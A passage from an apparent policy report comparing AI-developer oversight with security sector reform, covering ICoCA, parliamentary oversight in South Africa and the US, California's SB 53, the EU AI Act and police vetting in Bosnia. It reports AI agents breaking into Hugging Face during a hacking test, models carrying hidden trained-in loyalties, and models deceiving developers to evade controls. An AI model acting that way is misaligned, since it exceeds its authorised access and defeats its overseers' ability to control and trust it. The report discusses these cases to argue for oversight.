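A separate code from 2010, the International Code of Conduct, addresses the companies themselves. Firms that sign it promise to limit their guards' use of force, vet and train staff, report incidents and provide a way for people to complain. The Geneva-based International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA), founded in 2013, certifies and monitors these firms. Governments, companies and civil society groups each hold four of its twelve board seats, so the industry cannot outvote the other two groups.

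By October 2025, ICoCA had 177 companies, 60 civil society groups and eight member governments, among them the United States and the United Kingdom (ICoCA, 2025). Only 85 of the companies had full certification, while 22 were in transition and 70 were affiliates. Joining is voluntary, and the main pressure to join comes from clients who require certification in their contracts. Russia is not a member, and its Wagner Group, which fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries, never joined.

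Complaints start with the company. ICoCA's *Articles of Association* (2013) support a duty on members to run fair and accessible grievance procedures that offer effective remedies, and the association oversees how well they do this. ICoCA's *Registering a Complaint* also invites complaints directly to the association from anyone who has suffered harm or has reason to believe that a violation has occurred or is about to. The staff keep the information confidential and act only with the consent of the person concerned. The association can suspend or expel a company that won't remedy the problem, but it can't fine or imprison anyone.

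The International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) has received 48 complaints since 2015, five of them in 2024, and counts ten violations of the code by members. That is very few for companies that work in 106 countries and territories, many of them dangerous. Members may behave better than other firms, since they chose to join. Many people who live near guarded mines have probably also never heard of ICoCA, which is based in Geneva. ICoCA says that very few cases of corporate complicity in abuses by private security providers have led to successful prosecutions, which leaves most victims without a remedy.

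Its monitoring on the ground has also been limited. The association carried out its first field-based review in December 2024, more than a decade after its founding, at Barrick's North Mara gold mine in Tanzania. UN special rapporteurs had alleged human rights violations there and mentioned a certified security company. After talking to guards, managers, police and local people, the reviewers found no credible evidence against the company. However, their remit excluded the public security forces at the mine, so they could clear the company without establishing whether anyone else had committed the alleged abuses.

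An AI certifier could easily have the same blind spot. If it examined only the developer, it might find careful testing and sensible terms of use, while the agency that bought the model used it to compile files on journalists. If it examined only the agency, it would miss a hidden loyalty that someone had trained into the model.

The association wants to develop ways of monitoring technology companies that provide security services and is considering a revision of the code, which suggests that its members see the connection with technology. A student research group that worked with it went further, recommending that companies be treated as private security providers if they test warfare technology in conflict areas while giving military aid to the parties. This recommendation would cover a firm that takes its drones to a war, but probably not one that sells a general-purpose model to everybody.

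Client pressure, the main reason security companies have joined, also works differently for AI. A mining company that fears lawsuits wants guards who behave well. The US government, the most important security customer for frontier developers, spent 2026 trying to remove restrictions from its suppliers. Commercial customers such as banks and hospitals could demand certification instead, but they would mainly care whether the products they buy are reliable, not what a developer does for intelligence agencies.

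### The case against

Most of a frontier developer's products are civilian. People use the same models to write code, study for exams and draft letters, so calling the developer a security institution describes it by a small part of its work. Private military companies are a weak precedent for that label, because they sell guarding and fighting.

Worse, classifying the company as a security institution could put it under the control of the military and intelligence agencies without putting those agencies under anyone else's control. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) worry in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that governments will restrict publication and researchers' travel because the gap between civilian and military AI is unusually small. Classified funding could also bring university laboratories under military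 secrecy rules. They expect officials who don't understand the technology to over-regulate to guard against the worst case. Their paper deals mainly with AI weapons, and much of this is a forecast, but the cryptography affair gives it some support.

According to VandeHei, the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" and found it unclear why officials kept it secret, but approved of it as "smart, proactive thinking". That may be right, but outsiders can't tell, because the public doesn't know which models the administration stopped or what standard it applied. A company that thought the agency was punishing it for its politics would also find that hard to prove.

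SSR practitioners would not recommend such an arrangement for an army. In principle, a developer that counted as a security body would also have to answer to parliament and the courts. But governments can impose secrecy and executive control quickly, while a competent parliamentary committee takes years to build, as the delays in Kosovo and Timor-Leste showed.

A sensible compromise is to classify activities instead of companies. If a public body would need a legal mandate to do something, such as entering other people's computers, breaking encryption that is in use or choosing targets for an army, a developer that does it should face the same oversight. A developer's homework helper would remain an ordinary consumer product. This gives inspectors a reason to examine particular teams, contracts and tests without giving the defence ministry a reason to run the company.

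But a single model can do all of these things. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model with no military customer, and its agents were taking a test when they broke in. A rule that covered only security contracts would have missed it. Oversight would have to begin when a model becomes capable of such acts, whoever the customer is, and someone has to measure that capability. At present, developers know the most about what their models can do.

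### What the state can do to each

If a team at the NSA had broken into Hugging Face without orders, the president could have halted its work and dismissed the agency's director the same day, and Congress could have cut its budget. The state commands its agencies, funds them and appoints their leaders, but it had none of these powers over OpenAI. The company itself stopped the tests, locked away the research model, delayed some of its training and notified Hugging Face.

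Over a developer, the state has four weaker tools:

- Law can require almost anything, including inspection, but legislatures are slow and someone has to be able to check that the company complies.
- Licences let the state act before any harm occurs. They also give officials great power over the company, which is why it matters whether they have to publish their reasons.
- Contracts bind a developer only in what it sells to the government. They would not have covered OpenAI's July tests.
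- Liability makes a company pay for damage, but only after the event and only if the victim knows whom to sue. Hugging Face could find out who had attacked it. People who relied on a model with a hidden loyalty might never learn that it had harmed them.

Governments find it hard to settle on a mixture of these. *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) studies how the United States has tried to control private work on autonomous weapons. It argues that a government wants its suppliers to be both competent and obedient but can't have the most of both, because expert companies are hard to control and strict control makes their expertise less useful. In its account, Washington began by building capacity together with companies, moved to soft regulation through voluntary guidelines, then tried to build the capacity inside the state, and finally turned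 to binding rules with sanctions. Each approach left policymakers dissatisfied, so they kept switching. Fast technical progress pushed them towards leaving companies alone, while rivalry with other powers pushed them towards control.

ICoCA's code would count as soft regulation in this scheme. It requires little of the state and lets the companies keep most of their expertise, which helps explain why both sides accept it. The same arrangement would appeal to governments that want the best AI models quickly.

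All the state's tools also weaken if the state comes to depend on one supplier, as Feaver's calculation shows. In the earlier example, an officer who stood to gain 10 by disobeying obeyed because an even chance of a punishment of 30 made the expected loss 15. Suppose the officer is instead a supplier, and the government can't run its intelligence system without it, so officials carry out only a third of the punishments they otherwise would. The chance of punishment falls to one in six and the expected loss to 5, so the supplier gains by disobeying, even though the law and the contract haven't changed.

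*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes how an AI supplier might gain influence over government decisions without any bad intentions. The supplier writes limits into its model or terms of service, and its updates change how the model handles some requests. It can withdraw the service, and that possibility strengthens its position in negotiations. The customer may be unable to work out why the model refused a request at a critical moment. Over time, staff also get used to the model's habits and begin to plan around them. The government may then formally make every decision while the supplier determines which options the government sees.

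A surprise update is unlikely where the customer tests each new version before using it, as the Pentagon did with Claude. But an installed model soon falls behind when the best models improve every few months, and a department that wants the next version has to go back to the supplier.

The government also depends on AI companies to learn what their models can do. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test leading models by attacking them. Yet the companies told the government that their models had found weaknesses in encryption, so the NSA, the country's code-breaking agency, was relying on the firms it wanted to restrain for information about their progress.

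Wei and Shu's remedy is to make every model replaceable. The state would own the software that sends out tasks, applies the rules, records what happened and requires a human to approve any serious action. Commercial models would supply analysis through a common format, so that the state could swap one for another or continue in a reduced mode without any. They suggest that buyers ask whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification. Their argument is purely conceptual, and they keep the details of their design secret. The argument also assumes that a rival model of similar quality exists, from a company that doesn't insist on the same limits.

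A supplier that the state can replace overnight has little power to extort concessions from a ministry, but this also makes it harder for the supplier to refuse something wrong. Replaceability therefore strengthens the minister's control over the technology without, by itself, strengthening parliament's control over the minister. In Wei and Shu's design, the military operator keeps the records of what each model did. A parliamentary committee could examine them only if it had the legal right to request them and staff who could interpret them.

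## Parliamentary oversight

Most of the other mechanisms of security sector reform get their powers from parliament. Statutes allow inspectors to enter barracks and vetting panels to dismiss police officers. South Africa has one of the best long-term records of how a defence committee uses its own powers after the initial enthusiasm has faded.

### The five functions

DCAF's *Parliaments*, a short guide for reformers, lists five functions through which a legislature influences the security sector. Committees do most of the work. A defence committee might use the functions like this:

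1. Making law. The committee goes through a bill on who commands the army and when soldiers may operate at home, and proposes changes.
2. Approving budgets. It asks why the ministry wants forty new helicopters, and advises parliament to refuse the money if the answer is poor.
3. Overseeing. Members question the minister, visit bases, demand documents and open an inquiry when something goes wrong.
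4. Approving appointments. In some countries the committee interviews the people whom the government wants to put in charge. The US Senate confirmed Pete Hegseth as defence secretary in January 2025 by 51 votes to 50, after the vice president broke a tie.
5. Providing public debate. People can hear the case for and against a weapon or a war, and groups that the army has treated badly can complain in front of the minister.

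Parliaments differ most in their power over money. Some can only approve the government's budget, some can also reject it, some can amend it, and a few, including the US Congress, can write their own. DCAF points out that writing a budget takes a great deal of expertise. For fiscal 2027 the president requested $1,072.7 billion in the bill that funds the Department of Defense. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends a total only about $25 million lower, but it recommends $92 billion more than the president requested for munitions, drones, shipbuilding and other priorities, which implies cuts of about the same size elsewhere.

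The power to reject a whole budget is limited, because the governing party would have to vote against its own government. South Africa's parliament could only accept or reject the budget as a whole until 2009, when a new law let it amend money bills.

### South Africa's Defence Review

Under apartheid, President P. W. Botha took the main decisions on the use of force in the State Security Council, a body of ministers, generals and police and intelligence chiefs. Parliament had little say. The interim constitution of 1993 created a Joint Standing Committee on Defence, with members from both houses. It could investigate the force's budget, organisation, weapons, policy, morale and readiness, and recommend changes, though it could not order any. Every party with more than ten seats in the National Assembly, the lower house, could join, so the opposition was always in the room. The Assembly also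 had a defence committee of its own, the Portfolio Committee. (Intelligence had separate overseers.)

The joint committee started well. Former members remember regular meetings with full attendance, and a subcommittee monitored the merger of forces that had recently been fighting each other. In 1996 parliament approved a white paper that put the army under civilian authority and gave it a mainly defensive role. The Defence Review then had to turn those principles into numbers of soldiers, ships and aircraft.

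Parliament wanted the public to take part in the review, so military planes and buses brought religious leaders, community activists and women's organisations to regional workshops. The women's organisations raised matters that generals would probably have left out, such as communities that had lost their land to the military, environmental damage and soldiers who harassed women. The defence secretariat, the civilian side of the ministry, set up two subcommittees to deal with these complaints. Parliament approved the review in 1998, after about two years of work.

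Few countries have consulted as widely on defence as South Africa did, and its circumstances were unusually favourable for doing so. No foreign enemy threatened it. The army needed the trust of people it had recently treated as enemies, and many of the new ministers had spent years opposing it, so the officers also stood to gain from the workshops.

The consultation had much less influence over what the government did next. The government used the review's list of ships and aircraft to justify an arms purchase of about 30 billion rand, which it signed in December 1999 over the objections of peace groups. While companies were competing for the contracts, Tony Yengeni, who chaired the joint committee, accepted a large discount on a Mercedes from an arms company and hid it from parliament. A court convicted him of fraud in 2003 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

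### Twenty years of committee work

In 2014, after twenty years of parliamentary oversight, a second official review found South Africa's defence force "in a critical state of decline". *Collecting evidence on the use of parliamentary oversight tools* (Janse van Rensburg, Vreÿ and Neethling, 2020) examines how Parliament used five oversight tools drawn from international guides. It uses the records of both defence committees from 1994 to 2014 and interviews with 15 people, including nine former committee members from the governing and opposition parties.

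| Tool | Findings, 1994–2014 |
|---|---|
| Committee meetings | Up to 40 a year for the two committees together at their busiest. The joint committee did little after the 1998 review, and activity in both fell suddenly in 2012 and 2013. |
| Questions to the minister | 2,045 in all. The yearly number held up, but oral questions fell sharply. |
| Special inquiries | Very few, and most ended without a formal report or recommendations. |
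| Visits to bases | One visit with a published report in the first ten years and 13 visits in the next ten, with reports usually three to six months late. |
| External audits | Three mentions of the auditor-general's reports from 1998 to 2004, rising to a formal briefing every year. |

Overall they found a decline, which they attribute mainly to a lack of political will. Some former members said that from the third parliament (2004–2009) onwards, debate in the committees protected the government rather than holding it to account. The number of parliamentary questions supports their account. Members of the African National Congress (ANC), the ruling party, asked 124 questions on defence in the first ten years and 79 in the next ten. The party held about two-thirds of the seats in the Assembly throughout but asked only a tenth of the questions. Governing parties ask fewer questions in most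 parliaments, since their members can talk to the minister in private, but that doesn't explain why the number fell by more than a third.

The department also became less willing to answer questions. According to one interviewee, from about 2007 it began to classify information it had previously given in detail, saying it concerned "operational matters". It answered other questions superficially or not at all. An academic said officials would "soft soak" the members on base visits, and on one occasion the head of the delegation ended the visit at lunchtime without consulting the others.

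The joint committee seldom had enough members present to take decisions, because it often met on Friday mornings, when most members had already left for their constituencies, and because the two houses kept different timetables.

The evidence for a decline is more mixed than that conclusion suggests. Visits and audits increased over the period, though visits fell after 2009, and the Portfolio Committee met more often after 2000. Parliament has lost many of its minutes from the early years, so the first parliament's good reputation depends heavily on the memories of a few people who served in it. The researchers also counted how often members used each tool, which doesn't show whether the army changed anything as a result. Their strongest evidence is that neither committee held a special inquiry after South Africa's troubled intervention in Lesotho in 1998, or after rebels killed 13 South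 African soldiers in the Central African Republic in 2013.

Parliament's use of audits improved most steadily. An outside body did the investigating, members had only to read the result, and from 2005 the treasury instructed them in its guidelines to use it. Because audits required little courage from members, they survived a loss of political will better than the oversight tools that required members to embarrass their own minister.

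A constitution can also let opposition parties start inquiries that the government would rather avoid. In Germany, a quarter of the members of the parliamentary defence committee can force it to open an inquiry, with power to call witnesses and demand documents. Opposition parties used this rule in 2013 to investigate the Euro Hawk surveillance drone. The defence ministry had cancelled the drone after spending more than €500 million, because certifying it to fly in civilian airspace would have cost too much. The governing parties used their majority to clear the minister in the final report, but the opposition had already questioned witnesses and published its own conclusions. South Africa's opposition members had no comparable right to force an inquiry.

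Liberia's legislature had little chance to oversee the creation of the country's new army. After Charles Taylor fell in 2003, the United States undertook to build the army and paid a private contractor, DynCorp, to recruit and train it. Liberia's government was not a party to the contract, so legislators could not refuse payment or make a minister produce the paperwork. Recruitment began in 2006, two years before the legislature passed the law that sets out the army's duties. A parliament whose army rents AI from a foreign supplier, under terms that only the supplier and its home government have seen, could be in much the same position.

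### The American defence bill for fiscal 2027

Military AI in the United States is a good test of parliamentary oversight because Congress has and uses all five functions. Every year it passes a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy for the armed forces and authorises their programmes. A separate bill funds them.

Most American rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense wrote for itself and can rewrite. Congress has mainly asked for information. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires the secretary of defence to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days. The act for fiscal 2025 requires yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department has approved and deployed.

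In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went further and put binding rules into its draft for fiscal 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) sets out what they would require:

- Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".
- People must be able to supervise each system, stop it, and take manual control if it fails.
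- Each system must give its controllers enough data to monitor it, and keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
- The Pentagon's testing office must make sure that the systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.
- The department must keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- No one may use AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

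The directive already required "appropriate levels of human judgment" but never clearly defined them, so the list of mandatory features is an improvement. The rules on records matter most for oversight. They would require the department to keep the data a committee would need to find out, after a strike on the wrong building, what the system had recommended and why.

The draft omits the ban on AI choosing nuclear targets that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. It is less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic proposals, although surveillance was one of the two uses that Anthropic had refused to allow in February. The committee also wanted the military to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The Senate Armed Services Committee says in its summary that the bill permits a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems, while the Arms Control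 Association says the bill requires one. *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026) reports that a four-star general would lead it.

Two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, introduced most of the text of the rules on 8 June, and the Republican majority accepted it into the draft, which the committee finished two days later. The draft also included much of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, which aimed to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). South Africa's ruling party seldom accepted the opposition's proposals like this.

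The House of Representatives passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The two chambers then had to agree on one text. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged them to include strong safeguards in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a text for both chambers, appeared on 8 December. In its part on research, development and testing, the sections that concern AI and autonomy are narrow. One sets requirements for the autonomous operation of unmanned surface vessels, one starts a pilot programme on automated data security for AI systems, and one asks for a plan and a report on reconnaissance units built around drones.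 Another deals with the deputy directors of the testing office and the availability of its annual reports. A section on a "test and evaluation repository" concerns the centre that runs the Pentagon's test ranges, not the senators' record of failures and near misses.

None of the section headings in that part mentions general rules on human control of weapons, but the negotiators may not have dropped the June rules, because Congress can put them elsewhere in the act. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) shows that the previous year's act gave AI its own subtitle under cyberspace. The committee's vote did not make the June framework law. Unless some version of it passes, the limits on autonomous weapons will remain largely department policy, which the secretary can change before reporting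 to Congress.

### Whether Congress can use its powers over military AI

Congress has more authority over AI-enabled security agencies than almost any other parliament has over its own. It can ban a use outright, cut its funding, refuse to confirm the person in charge and demand the records. The executive can still ignore a duty to report, as Hegseth did when the committees got six letters without the explanation that the law required. Congress can respond by withholding money, as it did in the defence act for fiscal 2026, which held back a quarter of the travel budget of Hegseth's office until the Pentagon handed over unedited video of its strikes on boats off Latin America. In Feaver's terms, this raises C, the cost of punishment, though the sum is small for a department that spends about a trillion dollars a year.

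The bigger problem is a lack of technical expertise. Until 1995, the Office of Technology Assessment, with a staff of about 140, explained new technology to members of both parties in Congress. A new Republican majority closed it to save money. The Pentagon's testing office could fill part of the gap, but the department's budget request for fiscal 2027 proposed cutting that office by two-thirds, the same year senators wanted to make it responsible for testing autonomous weapons.

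Members of Congress get little time to read the defence bill. MeriTalk reported that the compromise text for fiscal 2026 ran to more than 3,000 pages and came out on a Sunday night. The House passed it that Wednesday. Few members can have read the AI sections closely, let alone worked out what the negotiators had removed from them.

A committee can learn a lot about a targeting system without anyone who understands the model. It can ask how many targets the system proposed last month, how many the officers rejected, and how long they spent on each. If officers approved 980 of 1,000 proposals after an average of 20 seconds, members could reasonably doubt that this was human judgement and ask for a sample of the 980. If the army classified all these figures, as the South African department did with its "operational matters", a small group of members with security clearance could still see them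 in private. Accepting a briefing on the system's accuracy instead would be a mistake, because the army would choose what to measure.

The evidence on attitude is mixed. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon, and friction is a better sign for oversight than the silence of the ANC's backbenchers. Reed and Coons got their text into the June draft with Republican help. But a president's party usually controls at least one chamber for part of the term, and its members have the same reasons to protect their government as South Africa's did. Most congressional committees can issue subpoenas (legal orders to testify or hand over documents) only if the chair or the majority agrees. Germany's rule would help, because it would let a quarter of a committee demand the records of an AI system after a bad strike,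 even if the majority objected.

### What is left when the target is a company

Parliament can still perform three of its five functions when dealing with a frontier AI developer. It can pass laws that bind the company, debate it publicly, and oversee it to some extent by calling its managers to give evidence. It has no say in who runs the company and little control over its income.

Summoning a company works best in the country where it is based. The US Congress can subpoena documents from American developers, and refusing can be a crime, although the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. Other parliaments have to rely on public embarrassment, or on someone who has the documents happening to visit. In 2018 a British House of Commons committee investigating disinformation repeatedly asked Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, to appear, and he refused. In November members of nine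 parliaments questioned another executive beside an empty chair bearing Zuckerberg's name. The committee had more success when the founder of a small company that was suing Facebook visited London. It ordered the founder to hand over internal Facebook emails that a Californian court had sealed, and published about 250 pages of them. Frontier developers have offices in many capitals, but the managers who decide what a model may do, and the records of those decisions, are mostly in California.

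The European Parliament is weaker still, because its committees can't compel anyone to testify. After Amazon declined to attend hearings about its warehouses, the parliament took away the access passes of the company's lobbyists in 2024.

### AI statutes and what they let lawmakers see

Legislatures can require developers by law to report routinely, so that oversight does not depend on summonses. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which came into force in January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single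 incident. The companies must also publish a report with each new model, protect whistleblowers, and, about every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models used only inside the company.

That last duty is unusual and valuable, because the public can test released models but not internal ones, such as the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

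Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The definition is narrow, as three of the four kinds of incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to bring out such behaviour. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking skill rather than deception, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the break-in counts.

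California's legislators receive less information about AI incidents than the state's emergency office, an executive agency. From 2027 they get a yearly report that aggregates the details and omits the companies' names. The office may also send them individual reports, but it must first weigh trade secrets and national security. A committee that wants to know what one developer reported depends on the office's discretion.

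California's penalty is also small, at up to $1 million per violation for a large developer. The European Union's AI Act allows fines on companies that make general-purpose models of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. A company that stood to gain €50 million by hiding a problem would profit from hiding it under California's law even if it were certain to be caught, unless the damage to its reputation outweighed the gain. Under the European maximum, a one-in-ten chance of detection would be enough to deter it.

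The AI Act places its strictest duties on models that pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission. The Commission can demand documents and examine the models, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine the developers. The European Parliament passed the act jointly with the member governments, but it receives only the Commission's general findings, such as a yearly assessment of whether to change the list of banned uses and a full evaluation every four years. Parliament can question the Commission about a particular developer, but confidentiality rules limit the answer.

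### The gap between the two targets

Neither law covers national security. The AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes or runs them. If a ministry of defence buys a general-purpose model also sold to the public, the maker still has duties for the public version, but the act doesn't govern the ministry's own system. Security is largely a matter for national governments under the EU's treaties, so the exemption was probably unavoidable. It leaves oversight of these systems to 27 national parliaments, some of which have strong defence committees. California's definition of catastrophic risk similarly excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which a state couldn't easily regulate anyway.

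Defence committees can question an agency about what it does with a model, but they usually have no right to learn how the developer trained it. The body that enforces the AI statute may learn nothing about the version that an intelligence service uses. Both could therefore miss a hidden loyalty in the model.

A bipartisan Senate bill from October 2026 would cover part of this gap. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), the bill would direct the defence secretary to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. This would strengthen the Pentagon's oversight of its suppliers, but the committees would benefit only as far as the Pentagon passed on what it learned. A department that depended on one supplier might be reluctant to report that supplier's faults.

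A parliament's authority over AI developers is patchy, but it can fix this by legislating. For example, it could require the emergency office or the Commission to show individual incident reports to a few security-cleared members, as many countries already do with intelligence. It is also less able to oversee developers than it is to oversee security agencies, because the companies write the reports and members have nobody like an auditor-general to check them every year.

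Members' attitude to overseeing AI companies may be better than their attitude to overseeing agencies, at least at first. Members of a governing party have less reason to protect a company than their own minister, and voters like to see rich executives questioned. The questions can be poor, though, and South Africa's former members complained of the same grandstanding. Companies also bring jobs, tax revenue and campaign donations, which can give members reasons to protect them. Trump and leading Republicans in Congress wanted the defence act for fiscal 2026 to block state AI laws, which would have threatened SB 53, but MeriTalk reported that both parties strongly resisted the measure and the negotiators left it out. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators tried in September 2026 to attach an exemption from competition law for AI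 to the next defence act. Some in Congress use the defence bill to pass rules for AI companies that might not get through on their own, and members then have to consider those rules along with shipbuilding, soldiers' pay and forest management.

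## Vetting of people, and whether AI models can be vetted

New laws and budgets do not change who serves in the security forces. After a war, the men who ran a detention camp may be staffing the police station next to it, and their former prisoners are unlikely to go there to report a burglary. Vetting is meant to keep such men out by checking each person's past conduct and fitness. The standard guidance, *Rule-of-Law Tools for Post-Conflict States* (2006) from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), concentrates on integrity, which covers respect for human rights, professional conduct and honesty with money. Competence is a separate matter, because training can remedy a lack of skill but not a record of torture.

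### Purges, trials and loyalty tests

In May 2003 Paul Bremer, the American administrator of occupied Iraq, signed two orders. One removed everyone in the top four ranks of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party from public employment and banned them from returning. The other dissolved the army. Together the orders put several hundred thousand people out of work, without any review of what each person had done. Bremer could grant exceptions to the party ban, but otherwise it applied on the basis of rank alone. It covered many teachers who had joined the party because their careers depended on it, but not a policeman who had tortured prisoners and held a lower rank.

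OHCHR objects to purges because they remove people who did nothing wrong and miss abusers who never joined the targeted group. Purges also deprive the state of skills it needs and leave many people with a grievance. Some of Iraq's dismissed officers later joined the insurgency, though the occupation would probably have provoked one anyway.

Vetting requires less proof than a criminal trial because it decides whether someone should hold a public job, not whether to punish them. Reviewers need only find that the person more likely than not committed the abuse, while a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The UN mission in Bosnia compared its screening to recruitment and insisted that it was independent of any court case, according to UN News' *UN mission explains screening process for Bosnian police officers* (2002). After a war, courts can rarely try every abuser, and losing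 a police career is at least some penalty. OHCHR adds that governments should not use vetting as an excuse to stop prosecuting.

Vetting also differs from a loyalty test, which is about what people believe or whom they support. In 1950 the University of California dismissed 31 professors who refused to sign an anti-communist oath, although nobody had shown they had done anything wrong.

### The procedure

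The UN guidance describes a long process, which comes down to six steps:

1. Registration. Every employee fills in a form about their career, including what they did during the war. This closes the list, so that a commander can't slip friends onto the payroll later. A serious lie on the form is itself a reason for removal.
2. Criteria. Anyone responsible for torture, extrajudicial killing or other gross violations must go. For lesser misconduct, reviewers ask whether the whole institution behaved that way, whether the person has admitted it, and how they have behaved since.
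3. Evidence. Investigators collect court records, personnel files, press reports and the findings of human rights groups, and file them by alleged perpetrator instead of by incident. They may also publish the names of staff and invite the public to come forward. They should treat old secret police files with great caution.
4. Hearing. The officer learns what the case is, sees the relevant evidence, may bring a lawyer, and gets a decision with reasons. The reviewers normally carry the burden of proof.
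5. Appeal. The officer can take the decision to a court or another independent body.
6. Replacement. Planners find out beforehand whether enough qualified people exist to fill the empty posts. They also plan for those who lose their jobs, because unemployed men with weapons training may turn to crime.

An independent commission should run all this, since an institution that needs vetting usually has something to hide.

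The commission can either review existing staff or run a reappointment process. In a review, staff keep their jobs unless the commission finds them unfit. In a reappointment, the government closes the old institution and everyone who wants to stay has to apply to a new one. Applicants must show that they are the best candidates, and they generally have no right to a hearing or judicial review, because nobody has a right to a public job. Reappointment is faster and makes it easier to change the size or ethnic make-up of a force. But it would also let a government get rid of every official it dislikes, so OHCHR accepts it only where an institution is fundamentally dysfunctional.

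### Why the hearing matters

Suppose a police force has 10,000 officers and 5 per cent of them, or 500, have committed serious abuses. A screening process catches 80 per cent of the abusers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. It removes 400 abusers and 475 of the other 9,500 officers, so more than half of the people it removes are innocent. It also leaves 100 abusers in a force of 9,125.

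If everyone who is flagged then gets a hearing, and the hearings clear 80 per cent of the innocent officers and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the abusers, the force loses 360 abusers and 95 innocent officers. The hearings save the careers of 380 innocent officers but also keep 40 more abusers in the force. Most police forces should accept that trade-off. It is less clear that a unit guarding nuclear weapons should, because one bad officer there could do enormous damage.

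The result depends heavily on how common abusers are. If they made up half the force, the same screening without any hearing would remove 4,000 abusers and only 250 people who were not.

### Bosnia's police

When the war in Bosnia ended in 1995, the country had about 44,000 police officers, many of them demobilised soldiers and paramilitaries. The authorities laid off the wartime reservists in 1996, which roughly halved the force before any vetting. The UN mission then registered the remaining officers, gave them provisional permission to work, and checked their backgrounds. Between August and December 2002, it decided who would receive a final certificate.

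The vetting criteria included citizenship, school qualifications and a human rights course. An officer living in a refugee's house could lose his job if he ignored an order to leave, which helped people displaced by the war to return. The mission sent two investigators to work on war crimes with the international tribunal in The Hague.

The totals vary with the source. The Venice Commission's *On a Possible Solution to the Issue of Decertification of Police Officers* (2005), an opinion from the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, gives 16,762 officers certified and 598 refused. *On Mount Olympus*, an investigation by the European think tank ESI, counts 793 barred out of about 18,000, or about 4.5 per cent. That total includes 556 officers whom the mission refused at the end and 237 who had lost their provisional permission earlier. The UN also overlooked some officers, and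 the border police alone reported 66 who had received neither a certificate nor a refusal.

Officers whom the UN rejected could never work in law enforcement again. They had eight days to ask for a review, without seeing the evidence or appearing in person, and the reviewers worked for the same mission. Some officers never learned the reason. ESI describes a border policeman whom the mission rejected over "invalid education credentials". His employer sent proof that his diploma was valid, but the decision stood. The mission's letter never reached him, and he found out only when he lost his job in April 2003, four months after the mission closed.

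Two police dog handlers lost their certificates after a raid on a Sarajevo restaurant in which officers allegedly beat people. They told investigators that they had not seen any violence, and the mission concluded that they had either taken part or covered for colleagues. Six weeks later a court acquitted all 19 officers who were charged, though the police had worn masks, so the acquittals don't prove that nothing happened. Jacques Klein, the head of the mission, told journalists, "Courts are one thing, and police standards another." He was right that the two can require different standards of proof, but the mission had never interviewed the two men.

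The mission's own reviews suggest that mistakes were common. ESI reports that the commissioner reconsidered the refusal in 123 of 471 cases, about a quarter, even though the reviewers heard only one side in person. The officers who never received their letters had no chance of a review.

After the UN left, at least 150 of the rejected officers went to court. Some Bosnian judges declared the dismissals unlawful, but international officials told the judges they had no power to question the UN's decisions. The Venice Commission agreed that Bosnian courts could not overturn the decisions, but it found that the UN had failed to give the officers a fair and independent examination. It said haste might explain this failure but did not justify it, and it recommended that three independent experts reopen about 150 cases. The Government of Bosnia and Herzegovina (2006) asked the Security Council for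 some way for the officers to appeal.

The Council answered in an April 2007 letter about what Security Council Report's *Update Report* describes as a long-standing dispute. The letter lifted the life ban, and most Bosnian police forces then let the officers apply for vacancies, but only as new recruits, according to *Protest in Front of a Wrong Address*, a statement from OHR, the international office that oversees the peace. No one reopened the individual decisions.

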